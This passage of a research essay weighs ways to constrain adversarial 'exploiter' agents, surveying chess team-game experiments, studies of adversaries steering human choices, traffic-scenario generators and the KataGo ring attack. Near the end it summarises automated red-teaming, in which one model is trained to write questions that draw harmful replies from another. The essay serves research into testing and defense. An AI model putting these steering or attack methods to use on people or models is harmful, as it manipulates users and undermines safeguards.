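Hamade and colleagues used a team form of chess in which each side has a strong engine and a weak one. Before every move, a fair coin flip determines which of the two will play it. The two can't consult each other. The weak player on both teams was the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100. The strong player on one team was Leela, searching 1,500 positions per move, which the researchers estimate gives it a rating of about 3050.

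The other team's strong player was an engine that looked two moves ahead, one by the opposing team and one by its own. Either player on a team could make that team's move, so the engine evaluated all four combinations of players, using models of the other players to predict their moves. It chose the move with the highest expected probability of winning. To save computing time, it searched only the five top-ranked moves in each position.

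The look-ahead engine's team scored 66.5 percent against Leela's, counting a draw as half a win. In ordinary chess against Leela, without partners, the look-ahead engine scored only 14 percent. The next table shows how much win probability each player lost per move, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Player | Look-ahead engine's team | Leela's team |
|---|---|---|
| Strong engine | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Maia | 3.37 | 4.21 |

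The look-ahead engine lost 0.21 points per move more than Leela, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 0.84 points per move more than the other Maia, although the two Maias were identical programs. The standard errors are at most 0.04 points.

The difference of 0.84 mixes two effects, because the engine could trick the opposing Maia or help its own. Hamade and colleagues separated them by testing two versions of the engine. The tricking version looked ahead only to the opposing team's reply, so it couldn't plan to help its partner, and it scored 62.5 percent. The helping version assumed that Leela would always reply for the other team, so it had no reason to set traps for Maia, and it scored 57 percent. Both figures have a standard error of about 1 point. Hamade and colleagues suspect that tricking is easier because nobody moves between the trap and the victim's reply.

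A floor might have blocked most of this or almost none of it, and we can't tell which from the averages. Suppose the floor bans moves that lose more than 2 points. The extra 0.21 points per move could come from giving up 10 points on one move in 48 to set a trap, and the floor would then remove all of those traps. It could also come from giving up half a point on 42 percent of moves, and the floor would then remove nothing. The limit to five candidate moves doesn't rule out large losses either, since the fifth-best move can be terrible in a position with only one good move.

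A floor of 1 point would also forbid some of the moves chosen by Leela, an engine rated 3050. Leela lost 1.16 points per move when judged by another copy of itself, which had the same settings but was somewhat stronger because it reused earlier calculations. Some of this loss must come from differences between two runs of the same engine.

The club player's exploiter might make larger sacrifices than the look-ahead engine did. In the team games, Leela answered half of the traps, and those traps only weakened the engine's own position. The club player answers every move herself, so a trap she would fall for always works. I therefore expect a floor to block more in an ordinary game than it would have blocked in the team games.

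A floor also makes the exploiter less human. The two Maias lost an average of between 3.4 and 4.2 points per move, which would be impossible if no single move lost more than 2. Players rated around 1100 must often make moves that a 2-point floor forbids. If the club player is rated around 1100, her regular opponents play unsound gambits and traps against her all the time, and she will never learn how she copes with them by playing an exploiter with a floor. The exploiter can still set any trap that doesn't worsen its position when she sees through it.

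The best argument for a floor is that the exploiter may be wrong about the learner. When Hamade and colleagues paired the engine that expected the 1100 version of Maia with the 1900 version, its score fell from 66.5 to 53 percent. An engine that expected the 1900 version scored 65.5 percent with it. A different engine, which combined Maia with tree search, fell from 56.5 to 41.5 percent in the same test. They suggest that engines built for weak players take more risks to exploit them, and that these risks backfire when a stronger player doesn't fall for the traps. A floor would limit how much the exploiter loses each time a trap fails.

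Similar losses appeared with models of particular people. Hamade and colleagues tested the look-ahead engine against 23 models, each fitted to one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. For each opponent, the engine used the standard Maia closest to that player's rating. Its median score was 53.3 percent, and it clearly beat 18 of the 23. Against models of two other players, an engine using a model of the actual person scored 68 and 66.5 percent, while one using the 1900 version of Maia scored 57 and 53 percent. Every player in these experiments was a program, so nobody knows how many of the traps would have worked on the people.

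### Starting positions

A designer can also restrict where games begin, for instance by starting each one from a position the club player has reached in her own games. The exploiter then can't use the opening to lead her into unfamiliar positions. This protects her if the exploiter's advantage comes from the positions it reaches rather than from the moves it makes once there.

Hamade and colleagues collected the positions that each team had faced, had each strong engine choose a move in all of them, and measured how much win probability Maia lost on its reply. They tested the look-ahead engine, Maia with tree search, and a version of Leela trained further on team games.

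| Engine compared with Leela | After Leela's move, Leela's team's positions | After the engine's move, same positions | After Leela's move, engine's team's positions | After the engine's move, same positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead engine | 3.25 | 4.47 | 3.65 | 4.39 |
| Maia with tree search | 3.60 | 3.89 | 4.50 | 4.85 |
| Retrained Leela | 3.87 | 3.95 | 4.33 | 4.46 |

When each engine moved in its own team's positions, Maia's replies lost 4.85 points after moves by Maia with tree search and 3.60 after moves by Leela, a difference of 1.25. When the two engines moved in the same positions, the difference was only about 0.3, so roughly three-quarters of the advantage came from the positions that the team had reached. The retrained Leela's advantage also almost vanishes on equal positions. But even from the same position, Maia lost 0.74 to 1.22 points more after the look-ahead engine's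 moves than after Leela's.

If a designer started games from a fixed set of positions and stopped them after a move or two, the first kind of exploiter would lose most of its power, but the look-ahead engine would lose little. Longer games would let the exploiter steer again. The positions also differed in other ways, such as which team was winning, so the comparison doesn't prove that the engines steered toward Maia's weaknesses in particular.

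If the exploiter can start only from certain positions, it can't find mistakes the learner makes before them. When all chess games begin after move 15, for example, it can't find the opening that gets a club player into trouble by move 10. But a well-chosen starting point can reveal more. An exploiter that starts in a rook ending can test how the club player handles it in every game, instead of perhaps one in thirty.

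### Letting a human model choose the move

Hamade and colleagues used a second team game, hand and brain, which restricts the strong engine more severely than any mask. The strong engine, the "brain", can only name a type of piece, such as a knight, so it has at most six options per turn. Maia, the "hand", then chooses a move with that type of piece at random, weighted by its own human-like probabilities.

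Maia with tree search, playing as the brain, scored 60 percent against a team with Leela as the brain, the best result of any engine in this game. Its choices made its own team lose 0.2 points more per move than Maia would have lost alone, so the result didn't come from improving its partner's play. But when it overruled Maia and got the move it wanted, the opposing team lost 4.8 points on the next move, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same. The two figures come from different positions, so some of the gap may have other causes.

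This restriction still allows the exploiter to make rare moves. If people would move a queen in only 1 percent of games, and the brain names the queen, Maia has to make a move that people rarely play. A designer who wants the exploiter's moves to be common as well as human-like would have to forbid the brain from naming pieces that people are unlikely to move.

### Fixed budgets

Other limits apply to a whole game. A designer might let the exploiter play up to three moves per game below the probability cut-off, or give up at most 10 percentage points of win probability in total. These limits let the exploiter set some rare traps but prevent it from playing strangely all the time.

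The best evidence on budgets comes from psychology. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. For each task, they first fitted a small neural network to records of people choosing without an adversary. They then stopped training the network, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it, and tested the adversary on paid online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

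In the choice task, a person chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice, a smiling face meant that the person had earned a cent, and a sad face meant that they had earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

Without a limit, the task would be trivial, since the adversary could always reward the target square and never reward the other. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore required it to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. Once a square had received 25, the program allowed no more. If the adversary waited too long to use its rewards, the program assigned the rest automatically on the last trials.

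The 157 people who faced the adversary chose the target 70 percent of the time, even though the two squares carried equal rewards. The model that Dezfouli and colleagues had fitted to 484 other people chose it 76.4 percent of the time. So the adversary could still steer choices within its reward budget, and most of the effect carried over from the model to real people.

It survived because the budget applies to the rewards the adversary places, while people respond to the rewards they find. Suppose somebody chooses the target on 70 trials and the other square on 30. The adversary could place all 25 of the other square's rewards on trials when that person chose the target. The person would then find 25 rewards in 70 tries of the target and none in 30 tries of the other square, and would reasonably conclude that the target was better.

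The adversary behaved much the same in simulations against the stand-in. It began by repeatedly rewarding the target. Once the stand-in had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally, to save rewards, and used up the other square's rewards when the stand-in was unlikely to see them. If the stand-in tried the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring it back. One simulated person tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square immediately after each such try.

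These tactics were specific to human-like learners. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each choice. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time, but got the stand-in for people to choose it only 58.1 percent of the time. The adversary trained against the stand-in reached 55.2 percent against Q-learning.

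An even split of rewards would protect people better if the adversary couldn't see their choices, though not completely. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report on a competition with the same task and budget, in which 3,521 people each faced one of the submitted algorithms. Their own algorithm won, drawing 69.8 percent of choices to the target. A fixed schedule that placed rewards without seeing any choices did 3 to 8 percentage points worse than the better of their two versions, so it still drew about 62 to 67 percent.

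Shani-Narkiss and colleagues based the winning algorithm on a guess that people like regular patterns, without a trained model of human choice. It rewarded the target at slowly growing intervals and broke off the pattern whenever a person strayed. People who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the others found 24.6. The steering left people worse off, though the amounts are tiny.

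Averages also hide differences between people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied adversarial reward schedules in two of the same tasks and classed 36 percent of subjects as resistant. Subjects' behavior before any steering predicted their susceptibility (correlation −0.60). They propose fitting a small model to each user's record and looking for changes outside the normal range. Checking the learner this way could catch steering that stays within a budget.

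In the second task of Dezfouli and colleagues, people had to press a key when they saw one kind of shape and do nothing when they saw another. Over 350 trials, nine shapes in ten required a press. The adversary had to keep that proportion and could choose only the order, and it never saw what an individual did. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people tended to make more mistakes, but not so close together that people would become alert. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference is statistically significant, but the gap of about two errors is small and the two groups took part at different times.

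The third task had no overall budget, but it limited the adversary to a few ordinary actions. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to keep as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random.

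Each of those repayments is something a person might do, and the harm came from their order, so a cut-off on single actions would not have stopped the adversary. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to make the two players' earnings equal, and it built trust in the same way before settling on fair repayments. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) has since applied the choice and investment tasks to language models, which suggests that engineers can use these tasks when the learner is a machine.

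For the club player, a budget of three rare moves per game would work much like the 25 rewards. The exploiter would save its rare moves for positions where she is most likely to go wrong. It would miss weaknesses that appear only after a long run of unusual moves, because it would use up its budget before reaching them. A designer could stop the exploiter from choosing when to play its rare moves by allowing them only at random points in the game, but most of those points would be positions where she has no weakness to find.

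### The clock and the chat box

An exploiter can also influence a person in ways other than its choice of moves. On many chess sites, it could send messages, offer a draw at a bad moment, or reply instantly to make the person feel rushed. Removing the chat box and the draw button is simple and takes away little that a chess player would want to practice.

Timing is harder to restrict. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted human decision-making, introduces an attack that works through timing, so designers have reason to take timing seriously. If the exploiter learns that the club player replies too quickly whenever her opponent does, it could take advantage of this by choosing how fast to play ordinary moves, and a mask on its moves would not prevent it.

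The designer could make the exploiter wait five seconds before every move. This stops the exploiter from using the timing of its moves against the player, but it also hides her habit of rushing against fast opponents, which may make her lose real games. Drawing each delay at random from human thinking times in similar positions would keep some of the pressure to rush. The delays would then depend on the position rather than on what the exploiter had learned about her, although the exploiter could still steer toward positions where people usually move fast.

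### Requiring the exploiter to be rational

The restrictions so far look at moves, positions or totals. A designer can also ask whether the exploiter's whole way of playing would make sense for somebody who wanted to do well. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* turns this into a precise rule. The exploiter may pursue any goal O, such as a low score for the learner, but only with a policy that is a best response to at least one possible partner:

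maximize O(π), subject to π ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′, judged by the exploiter's own reward in the game. The partner π′ can be imaginary and doesn't have to resemble the learner.

The paper explains the rule with a small cooperative game. The learner has two actions and does well only if the adversary picks the matching one. The adversary also has a third action that takes a point from both players whatever the learner does. An unrestricted adversary always picks this third action, so the learner can't improve its score. The rule forbids the action because it isn't the best choice with any partner. The adversary can still pick the action that doesn't match the learner's, because that would be the best choice with a partner who chose differently. The learner can then guarantee an average score of 0.5 by choosing each of its actions half the time.

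Checking every imaginary partner is impossible in a large game, so the method trains one, called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to maximize its own reward when paired with the manipulator, so it learns to play rationally. The manipulator is trained to make the adversary bad for the learner, which it can do only by changing what kind of partner it is. After training, the designers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

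In the kitchen game Overcooked, the rationality rule separated real incompatibility from sabotage. Two earlier methods searched for pairs of agents that did well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. In a small kitchen, their agents scored 220 to 240 with copies and about 1 or 2 with each other. The low scores came from agents blocking the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. With the rationality rule, agents scored 240 both with copies and with each other, so this kitchen had little real incompatibility.

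Even with the rule, the test could expose some weaknesses and distinguish a fragile agent from a sturdy one. In the coin-collecting game from the first section, one rational adversary cut the score of an agent that had practiced with copies of itself from 0.98 to 0.16, while an agent trained with the new method still scored 0.84 against it. Other methods from the same year restrict the adversary differently. According to the paper, one by Chaudhary and colleagues searches only among behaviors that a generative model can produce.

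The rule hides any weakness that only a self-defeating opponent would expose. A designer of driving software might want to find such weaknesses, since a few real drivers do act against their own interests.

In chess, the rule excludes nothing. Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so the policy that hurts the learner most also earns the exploiter the most against it. The exploiter is therefore a best response to the learner, and the learner counts as the partner under the rule. The blocker that lay on the ground while the runner fell over satisfies the rule for the same reason.

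For the rule to constrain the exploiter in chess, the designer would have to restrict the partners. If the only permitted partner is a perfect player, the exploiter may play only moves that are objectively as good as the best one, which amounts to a soundness floor of zero. If the partners are instead a typical group of the club player's clubmates, the exploiter must play in a way that would also score well against them. A trap that works only on her would then break the rule, but 3...Nd4 would satisfy it if enough of her clubmates took the pawn.

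## What the constraints cost in weaknesses found

These constraints keep the exploiter away from some actions that would have exposed weaknesses. Several groups that test driving software have measured this effect by training one simulated car, the exploiter, to make a tested car crash, and comparing versions that must drive naturally to different degrees. In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring tension between danger and realism. A search that rewards only danger can produce unrealistic driving, while strict realism may leave the exploiter less able to create dangerous situations.

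### Four measures of discovery cost

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of games or simulated drives in which the learner fails. If an exploiter wins 60 percent of games without a constraint and 40 percent with one, the constraint lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, or a third. But the learner also fails without an exploiter. If the club player already loses 30 percent of her games to ordinary opponents, the unconstrained exploiter added 30 points and the constrained one added 10, so the constraint removed two-thirds of the exploiter's effect.

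One can also count distinct weaknesses, since a thousand wins with the same trap reveal only one. This requires a rule for deciding when two failures are the same, and the rule can't be based on the game's result alone. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that two crashes can earn an exploiter the same score even if one driver noticed another car too late and the second driver steered erratically.

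An exploiter can have the same success rate against two drivers with different weaknesses. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two rule-based drivers each crashed in 51.43 percent of runs against the same kind of exploiter. The first had side impacts in 43 percent of runs and frontal impacts in 11 percent. The second had front, side and rear impacts, each in about 25 percent of runs. A run could count under more than one type.

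A third measure is computation per weakness, the total computation used in training divided by the number of distinct weaknesses found. A constraint can raise this ratio by preventing the exploiter from finding some weaknesses, or lower it by ruling out hopeless strategies that the exploiter would otherwise try for thousands of games.

The last measure is the benefit to the learner, or how much less often she fails against her actual opponents after training on what the exploiter found. The club player cares most about this measure, and it takes the longest to obtain.

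The four-move example shows how much these measures can differ. The last column of the table gives the average number of visits to the position that a trained exploiter needs to play both traps at least once.

| Penalty weight λ | Expected exploit value | Trap C | Trap D | Visits until both traps appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 0.048 | 9% | 1% | 101 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 11.5% | 1.7% | 59 |
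| 0.3 | 0.106 | 19.2% | 5.8% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.431 | 26.1% | 58.2% | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.593 | 2.2% | 97.7% | 46 |
| No penalty | 0.60 | 0% | 100% | never |

The exploit value rises with each row down the table, but the exploiter reveals both traps fastest at an intermediate penalty. It rarely sets either trap under a strong penalty, while under a weak one it sets D nearly every time and C disappears from its games. Do and colleagues warn that a generator of driving tests may narrow in the same way, settling on a small family of crashes that are easy to produce.

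Ranking by benefit to the learner gives a different order again. Against ordinary opponents, the club player loses 0.027 points per visit to trap C (9 percent of 0.30) and 0.006 to D. Learning to handle C is therefore worth more than four times as much to her, yet she learns only about D from the unpenalized exploiter, which has the highest success rate.

Success rates are also less informative when they are very low or very high. Do and colleagues note that a weak generator causes too few failures to learn from, while a weak driver fails almost every test, so its failures don't distinguish one test from another.

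### A reward for driving like people

*Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* compares an exploiter with and without a KL term. The researchers first trained a model of human driving on recordings from a 640-meter stretch of highway and an urban intersection. The baseline exploiter earned reward for approaching and hitting the tested car, and lost reward for hitting anyone else. The constrained exploiter also earned a naturalness reward, which shrinks as KL(human‖exploiter) grows and reaches zero at 25 nats.

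| | Highway, baseline | Highway, constrained | Intersection, baseline | Intersection, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Adversariality | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Adversariality here is the normalized reward for approaching and hitting the tested car. The constraint reduced adversariality much more at the intersection than on the highway, and improved naturalness less. The researchers attribute the small improvement in naturalness at the intersection to slower traffic and fewer lanes, which already limit how strangely a car can behave.

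They also ran 2,000 simulations and report mainly the highway results. The constraint lowered the share of runs with a collision with the tested car from 62.84 to 42.17 percent, a drop of about a third. Collisions with other vehicles fell from 9.09 to 5.79 percent.

The value of the missing third depends on which types of collision it contained. The researchers sorted collisions into ten types and labeled three of them counter-intuitive: rear impacts at extreme speed, T-shaped collisions and rear-to-rear collisions. The baseline produced all three, and the constrained exploiter produced none. If a third of the baseline's collisions belonged to these types, the constraint may have removed nothing useful to a tester. If only a few did, it also removed hundreds of plausible collisions. The label is debatable for T-shaped collisions, because real drivers do hit the sides of other cars at intersections.

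The naturalness score also overstates how human the constrained exploiter was. The researchers measured naturalness with the formula they had used as a reward, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. If the score is a plain average over time steps, 0.81 still corresponds to a divergence of about 4.8 nats per step.

Other figures support this doubt. In ordinary simulated traffic, acceleration ranged from −3.09 to 2.08 meters per second squared. The constrained exploiter's ranged from −4.94 to 6.25, and the baseline's from −6.69 to 10.58. The constrained exploiter's steering values reached 1.64 radians (94 degrees), compared with 0.73 radians in ordinary traffic. The researchers set no limits on its actions. A hard limit on steering would have ruled out the oddest ones.

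The form of the reward may explain why so much strange driving remained. The naturalness reward could add at most 0.02 per step, while a collision with the tested car earned 1. The divergence also puts the human model first, and that order doesn't rule out actions people never take. Once the divergence passed 25 nats, stranger driving brought no further penalty.

To compare the two exploiters overall, the researchers combined naturalness and adversariality into one weighted score. They report a gain of 44 percent on the highway and 1 percent at the intersection. Their four scores match a simple average of the two measures, with adversariality x first rescaled to (x + 1)/2. For example, the constrained exploiter's adversariality of 0.52 at the intersection becomes 0.76, and averaging that with its naturalness of 0.77 gives the reported score of 0.765.

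This rescaling halves every difference in adversariality but leaves differences in naturalness unchanged. With equal weights on the values in the table, the highway gain is still about 43 percent, but the intersection's 1 percent gain becomes a loss of about 12 percent. The intersection result also depends on the weights, since the constrained exploiter scores higher there on the table's values only if adversariality counts for less than about 36 percent of the total. The claim that the constraint improves overall effectiveness is therefore fairly well supported for the highway but doubtful for the intersection.

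### SAGE and the choice of learner

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, measured success at several settings of one system, SAGE, which changes the path of one vehicle in a recorded traffic scene. They started with a network trained on recorded traffic to propose possible paths for a vehicle. They then fine-tuned two copies, one with collisions weighted nine to one over realism and the other with the weights reversed.

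SAGE can produce behavior between that of its two networks without training a third. It averages their parameters in the proportion the user wants, then ranks the resulting paths using the user's adversarial weight, which runs from 0, where only realism counts, to 1. The realism penalty is a formula covering harsh acceleration, sharp turns and spinning in place, and doesn't measure divergence from human play.

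SAGE was tested against four drivers. The first replays the recorded path of the original car and can't react to anything. The second follows the car ahead at a safe distance and changes lanes by simple rules. The third learned to drive by reinforcement learning in ordinary traffic. The fourth is an autopilot that knows the exact position of every vehicle and slows down when it predicts a collision. The table gives the percentage of scenes that ended in a collision for SAGE and two earlier methods, CAT and a hand-written rule that makes a car cut in or block.

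| Tested driver | SAGE, weight 0 | SAGE, weight 0.5 | SAGE, weight 1 | CAT | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 16% | 50% | 76% | 95% | 100% |
| Car-following | 14% | 21% | 34% | 43% | 61% |
| Learned | 11% | 14% | 28% | 30% | 66% |
| Autopilot | 5% | 11% | 20% | 18% | 24% |

Against replayed traffic, SAGE's crash rate at full strength is 19 points lower than CAT's. But a replayed driver can't react, so it has no skill to test, and it crashed in 16 percent of scenes even when SAGE was set only to be realistic. Against the learned driver the gap shrinks to 2 points, and against the autopilot SAGE does slightly better than CAT. Both of these differences are probably too small to mean much, since each rate has a standard error of roughly 2 points if the tests used about 370 scenes, the number in SAGE's training set.

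The way these methods plan their attacks probably explains part of the pattern. Each one uses the tested driver's behavior in the unaltered scene to plan a path that intercepts the driver. A replayed car will be exactly where the plan predicts, but a driver that reacts may have braked or moved over by then. The extra collisions that CAT gets from less realistic driving mostly disappear when the tested driver can react.

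The middle setting looks much less effective against drivers that react. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 added 34 points against replayed traffic but less than 3 against the learned driver. A designer who chose the penalty using the easier test, replayed traffic, would think a weight of 0.5 was enough and then find almost no weaknesses in the learned driver.

CAT chooses only from 32 paths proposed by a network trained on recorded traffic, picking the one most likely to cause a collision. In the replay test, its choices still scored worst of any method for unnatural maneuvers, at 8.9 compared with 1.4 for SAGE at full strength. The network's proposals will include some that no driver would follow, and selecting for collisions tends to pick those, much as a chess exploiter would seek out Maia's errors.

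Nie and colleagues also compared the overall distributions of acceleration, speed and turning rate with those in recorded traffic. CAT was closer to the recordings than full-strength SAGE in acceleration and speed, but further away in turning rate. They interpret this as a sign that SAGE finds rare but coherent behavior, but SAGE may equally have learned to satisfy its own realism formula, which only penalizes values past certain limits.

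### Constraints that help the search

A constraint doesn't always lower the success rate. SAGE has a feasibility rule alongside its realism penalty: in training, any path that stays within the road rules ranks above any path that crosses a solid line or hits an object, however dangerous the second path is. Nie and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version against replayed traffic at full adversarial weight:

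| Version | Collisions | Line-crossing penalty | Object-crash penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAGE | 76.2% | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| No feasibility rule | 66.4% | 11.65 | 3.85 |
| Feasibility as an ordinary penalty | 78.1% | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| No realism penalty | 77.8% | 1.76 | 0.71 |

Without the feasibility rule, SAGE broke far more road rules and caused fewer collisions with the tested car. Nie and colleagues say the network learned to exploit off-road shortcuts. Cars that left the road may often have hit something else before reaching the tested car, which would explain the drop in collisions with it. Replacing the rule with an ordinary penalty made little difference to those collisions but led to more violations.

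The rule shapes training but doesn't block anything afterwards, so some violations remain. Assuming penalties of 50 for crossing a solid line and 10 for hitting an object, full SAGE crossed a line in about 2 percent of cases and hit an object in about 7 percent. These rates agree with the feasibility rate of nearly 90 percent that Nie and colleagues report. A true action mask would have removed these violations too.

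E², a 2026 system by Guo and colleagues, shows both effects. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic traffic in many small steps, and it pushes each step toward a collision. Its theoretical objective penalizes this push by the KL divergence of the altered traffic from the model's normal traffic, with the exploiter's distribution as the first argument. In practice, one term pushes toward collisions and another toward physically possible, rule-abiding movement.

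E² controls only a few cars so that the rest of the traffic stays normal. With the number of controlled cars fixed, choosing them at random produced failures in 28.57 percent of runs. Choosing the cars that interacted most with other traffic raised this to 31.43 percent. When E² also excluded parked cars and cars whose routes would never meet the tested car's, failures rose to 53.57 percent, because the excluded cars were mostly useless as attackers.

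The term that governs how the chosen cars move had the opposite effect:

| Terms in use | Failure rate | Impact speed (m/s) | Realism score | Runs off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible movement only | 3.6% | 3.7 | 0.765 | 0.19% |
| Collision only | 87.9% | 17.0 | 0.729 | 1.44% |
| Both | 51.4% | 2.1 | 0.746 | 0.10% |
| Both, plus a planned pattern | 57.1% | 6.6 | 0.785 | 0.31% |

Adding the plausibility term to the collision term lowered the failure rate by 36 percentage points. Cars leaving the road can't account for this drop, since they did so in only 1.44 percent of runs without the plausibility term. The remaining collisions were also much gentler, with the average impact speed falling from 61 to about 8 kilometers per hour (2.1 meters per second). A count of failures doesn't capture this change, which matters because testers usually care more about high-speed crashes. However,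 the gentler collisions may reflect how drivers usually make contact in dense traffic.

The planned pattern in the last row is a rough sketch of which car should disturb which, inserted partway through generation. It raised both the failure rate and the realism score. However, the reported rates are consistent with about 140 runs, and with so few, the difference between 51 and 57 percent could be due to chance.

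Comparing different methods shows little about how many failures a realism constraint keeps them from finding. On one set of recorded scenes, three methods had realism scores between 0.73 and 0.75, but E² had a failure rate of 60 percent and the other two had rates of 31 and 37 percent. STRIVE scored lower for realism than E², at 0.61, but also caused fewer failures, at 51 percent. A better search can outweigh a stricter constraint, so researchers can measure the constraint's effect only by changing it within the same method. Even then, success may drop because training failed, as probably happened with Casper's football agents.

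### What learners gain from training

Nie and colleagues also trained new drivers against each kind of adversary and tested them in four kinds of traffic. The first four columns give crash rates, and the last two give the share of the route completed and the average speed in ordinary recorded traffic.

| Trained against | SAGE traffic | CAT traffic | Rule-based traffic | Ordinary traffic | Route completed | Speed |
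|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 9.27 |
| CAT | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 7.21 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 6.00 |
| No adversary | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 9.03 |

In SAGE's traffic, the driver trained against SAGE had a crash rate of 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the driver trained against CAT, but it had the advantage of having trained against that traffic. In CAT's traffic, the CAT-trained driver did very slightly better. The fairest comparisons are in rule-based and ordinary traffic, where SAGE's driver was ahead by 0.055 and 0.02, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.04 to 0.05 on each figure.

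SAGE's and CAT's drivers differed more clearly in route completion. In ordinary traffic, SAGE's driver completed 77 percent of its route and CAT's 67 percent, each with a margin of 2 points. The hand-written rule had the highest success rate against every tested driver and produced the slowest driver. That driver had the fewest crashes in ordinary traffic but was a third slower than the driver trained without an adversary. In SAGE's traffic, it completed 50 percent of its route, compared with 62 percent for the driver trained without an adversary.

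A driving agent that expects every car to swerve at it learns to hang back. Similarly, a chess player who practiced only against bizarre traps might start refusing every free pawn, and so win fewer games even though she fell for fewer traps.

These results suggest that giving up some success for realism can help the learner, but they don't isolate realism as the cause. SAGE also introduced adversarial scenes to its driver in stages, raising their share of training episodes from 10 to 90 percent and making the behavior in them more aggressive. CAT might have produced a less timid driver if it had built up in the same way.

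Guo and colleagues trained a driver on E²'s scenes and compared failures before and after. On the scenes used for tuning, failures fell by 100 percent at low adversarial intensity and by about 43 percent at double that intensity. On scenes the driver hadn't trained on, they fell by 30 to 37.5 percent. The results on new scenes are the better measure of benefit, because the driver may have memorized some of the tuning scenes. The driver also accelerated much less on the new scenes, which Guo and colleagues interpret as caution.

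### The Go attack that human records would have hidden

The attack on KataGo that Wang and colleagues discovered is the best argument against constraining an exploiter too early. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it's too late to save, and loses the whole ring at once. A competent human player would normally see the danger.

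That adversary's training did not reward human-like play, yet people could learn the attack. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to beat a KataGo bot on a public server in over 90 percent of his games.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a penalty for diverging from human play would have hidden the attack, but a rough calculation with invented numbers suggests it would have. Suppose the attack needs 50 slightly odd moves, each with a probability of 5 percent under a model of human play. Playing all of them diverges from the model by 50 × ln 20, or about 150 nats. The attack raises the adversary's chance of winning from almost nothing to 97 percent, a gain of 0.97 points. The adversary would therefore use it regularly only if the penalty's weight, λ, were below 0.97/150, or about 0.0065.

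By contrast, a single move that people play once in a hundred games adds only 4.6 nats of divergence. If that move were worth 0.97 points, the exploiter would play it often at any λ below about 0.2. A KL penalty therefore discourages long, mildly unusual plans much more than sudden, very unusual tricks. In chess, an exploiter trained with this penalty would tend to miss odd opening systems and slow maneuvers but still find many one-move traps.

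The answer could change once people know the attack. Suppose one Go player in a million always uses it, and the model predicts from enough earlier moves to identify such a player. The whole plan then diverges from the model by at most ln 1,000,000, or about 14 nats, and becomes worthwhile at a λ of about 0.07. But a model trained on ordinary games is unlikely to learn anything reliable about one player in a million.

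The results of later defenses suggest that the weakness was broad, not limited to one sequence of moves. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defenses: training KataGo on hand-built positions with such rings, running repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some stopped the attacks already known, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring attack. An exploiter kept close to human games might have missed every version of it.

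### Automated testing of language models

Companies that build language models also use exploiters. One model writes questions meant to draw harmful or offensive answers from another, and is trained on a classifier's scores of those answers. Here the reference policy is usually the question-writing model before this training, so the penalty keeps the questions fluent and varied but doesn't tie them to what users ask.

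Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, varied the weight of such a penalty. With the weakest penalty tested, the questions drew offensive replies more than 40 percent of the time, but many of the questions were variations on a single theme. Stronger penalties produced more varied questions and fewer offensive replies. This matches the four-move example, in which the success rate keeps rising even after the exploiter shows only one trap.

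More recent methods aim to make attacks more varied without making them less successful. *Active Attacks* (2025), by Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, periodically trains the tested model to resist the attacks found so far. Those attacks then earn less reward, which pushes the exploiter toward others. The paper reports much better coverage than an earlier method with about 6 percent more computation. In chess, the equivalent would be to teach the stand-in the correct reply to each trap before the next round of training. This addresses variety but not relevance, because a new attack can still be something no ordinary user would type.

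### Filtering afterwards or changing the penalty in stages

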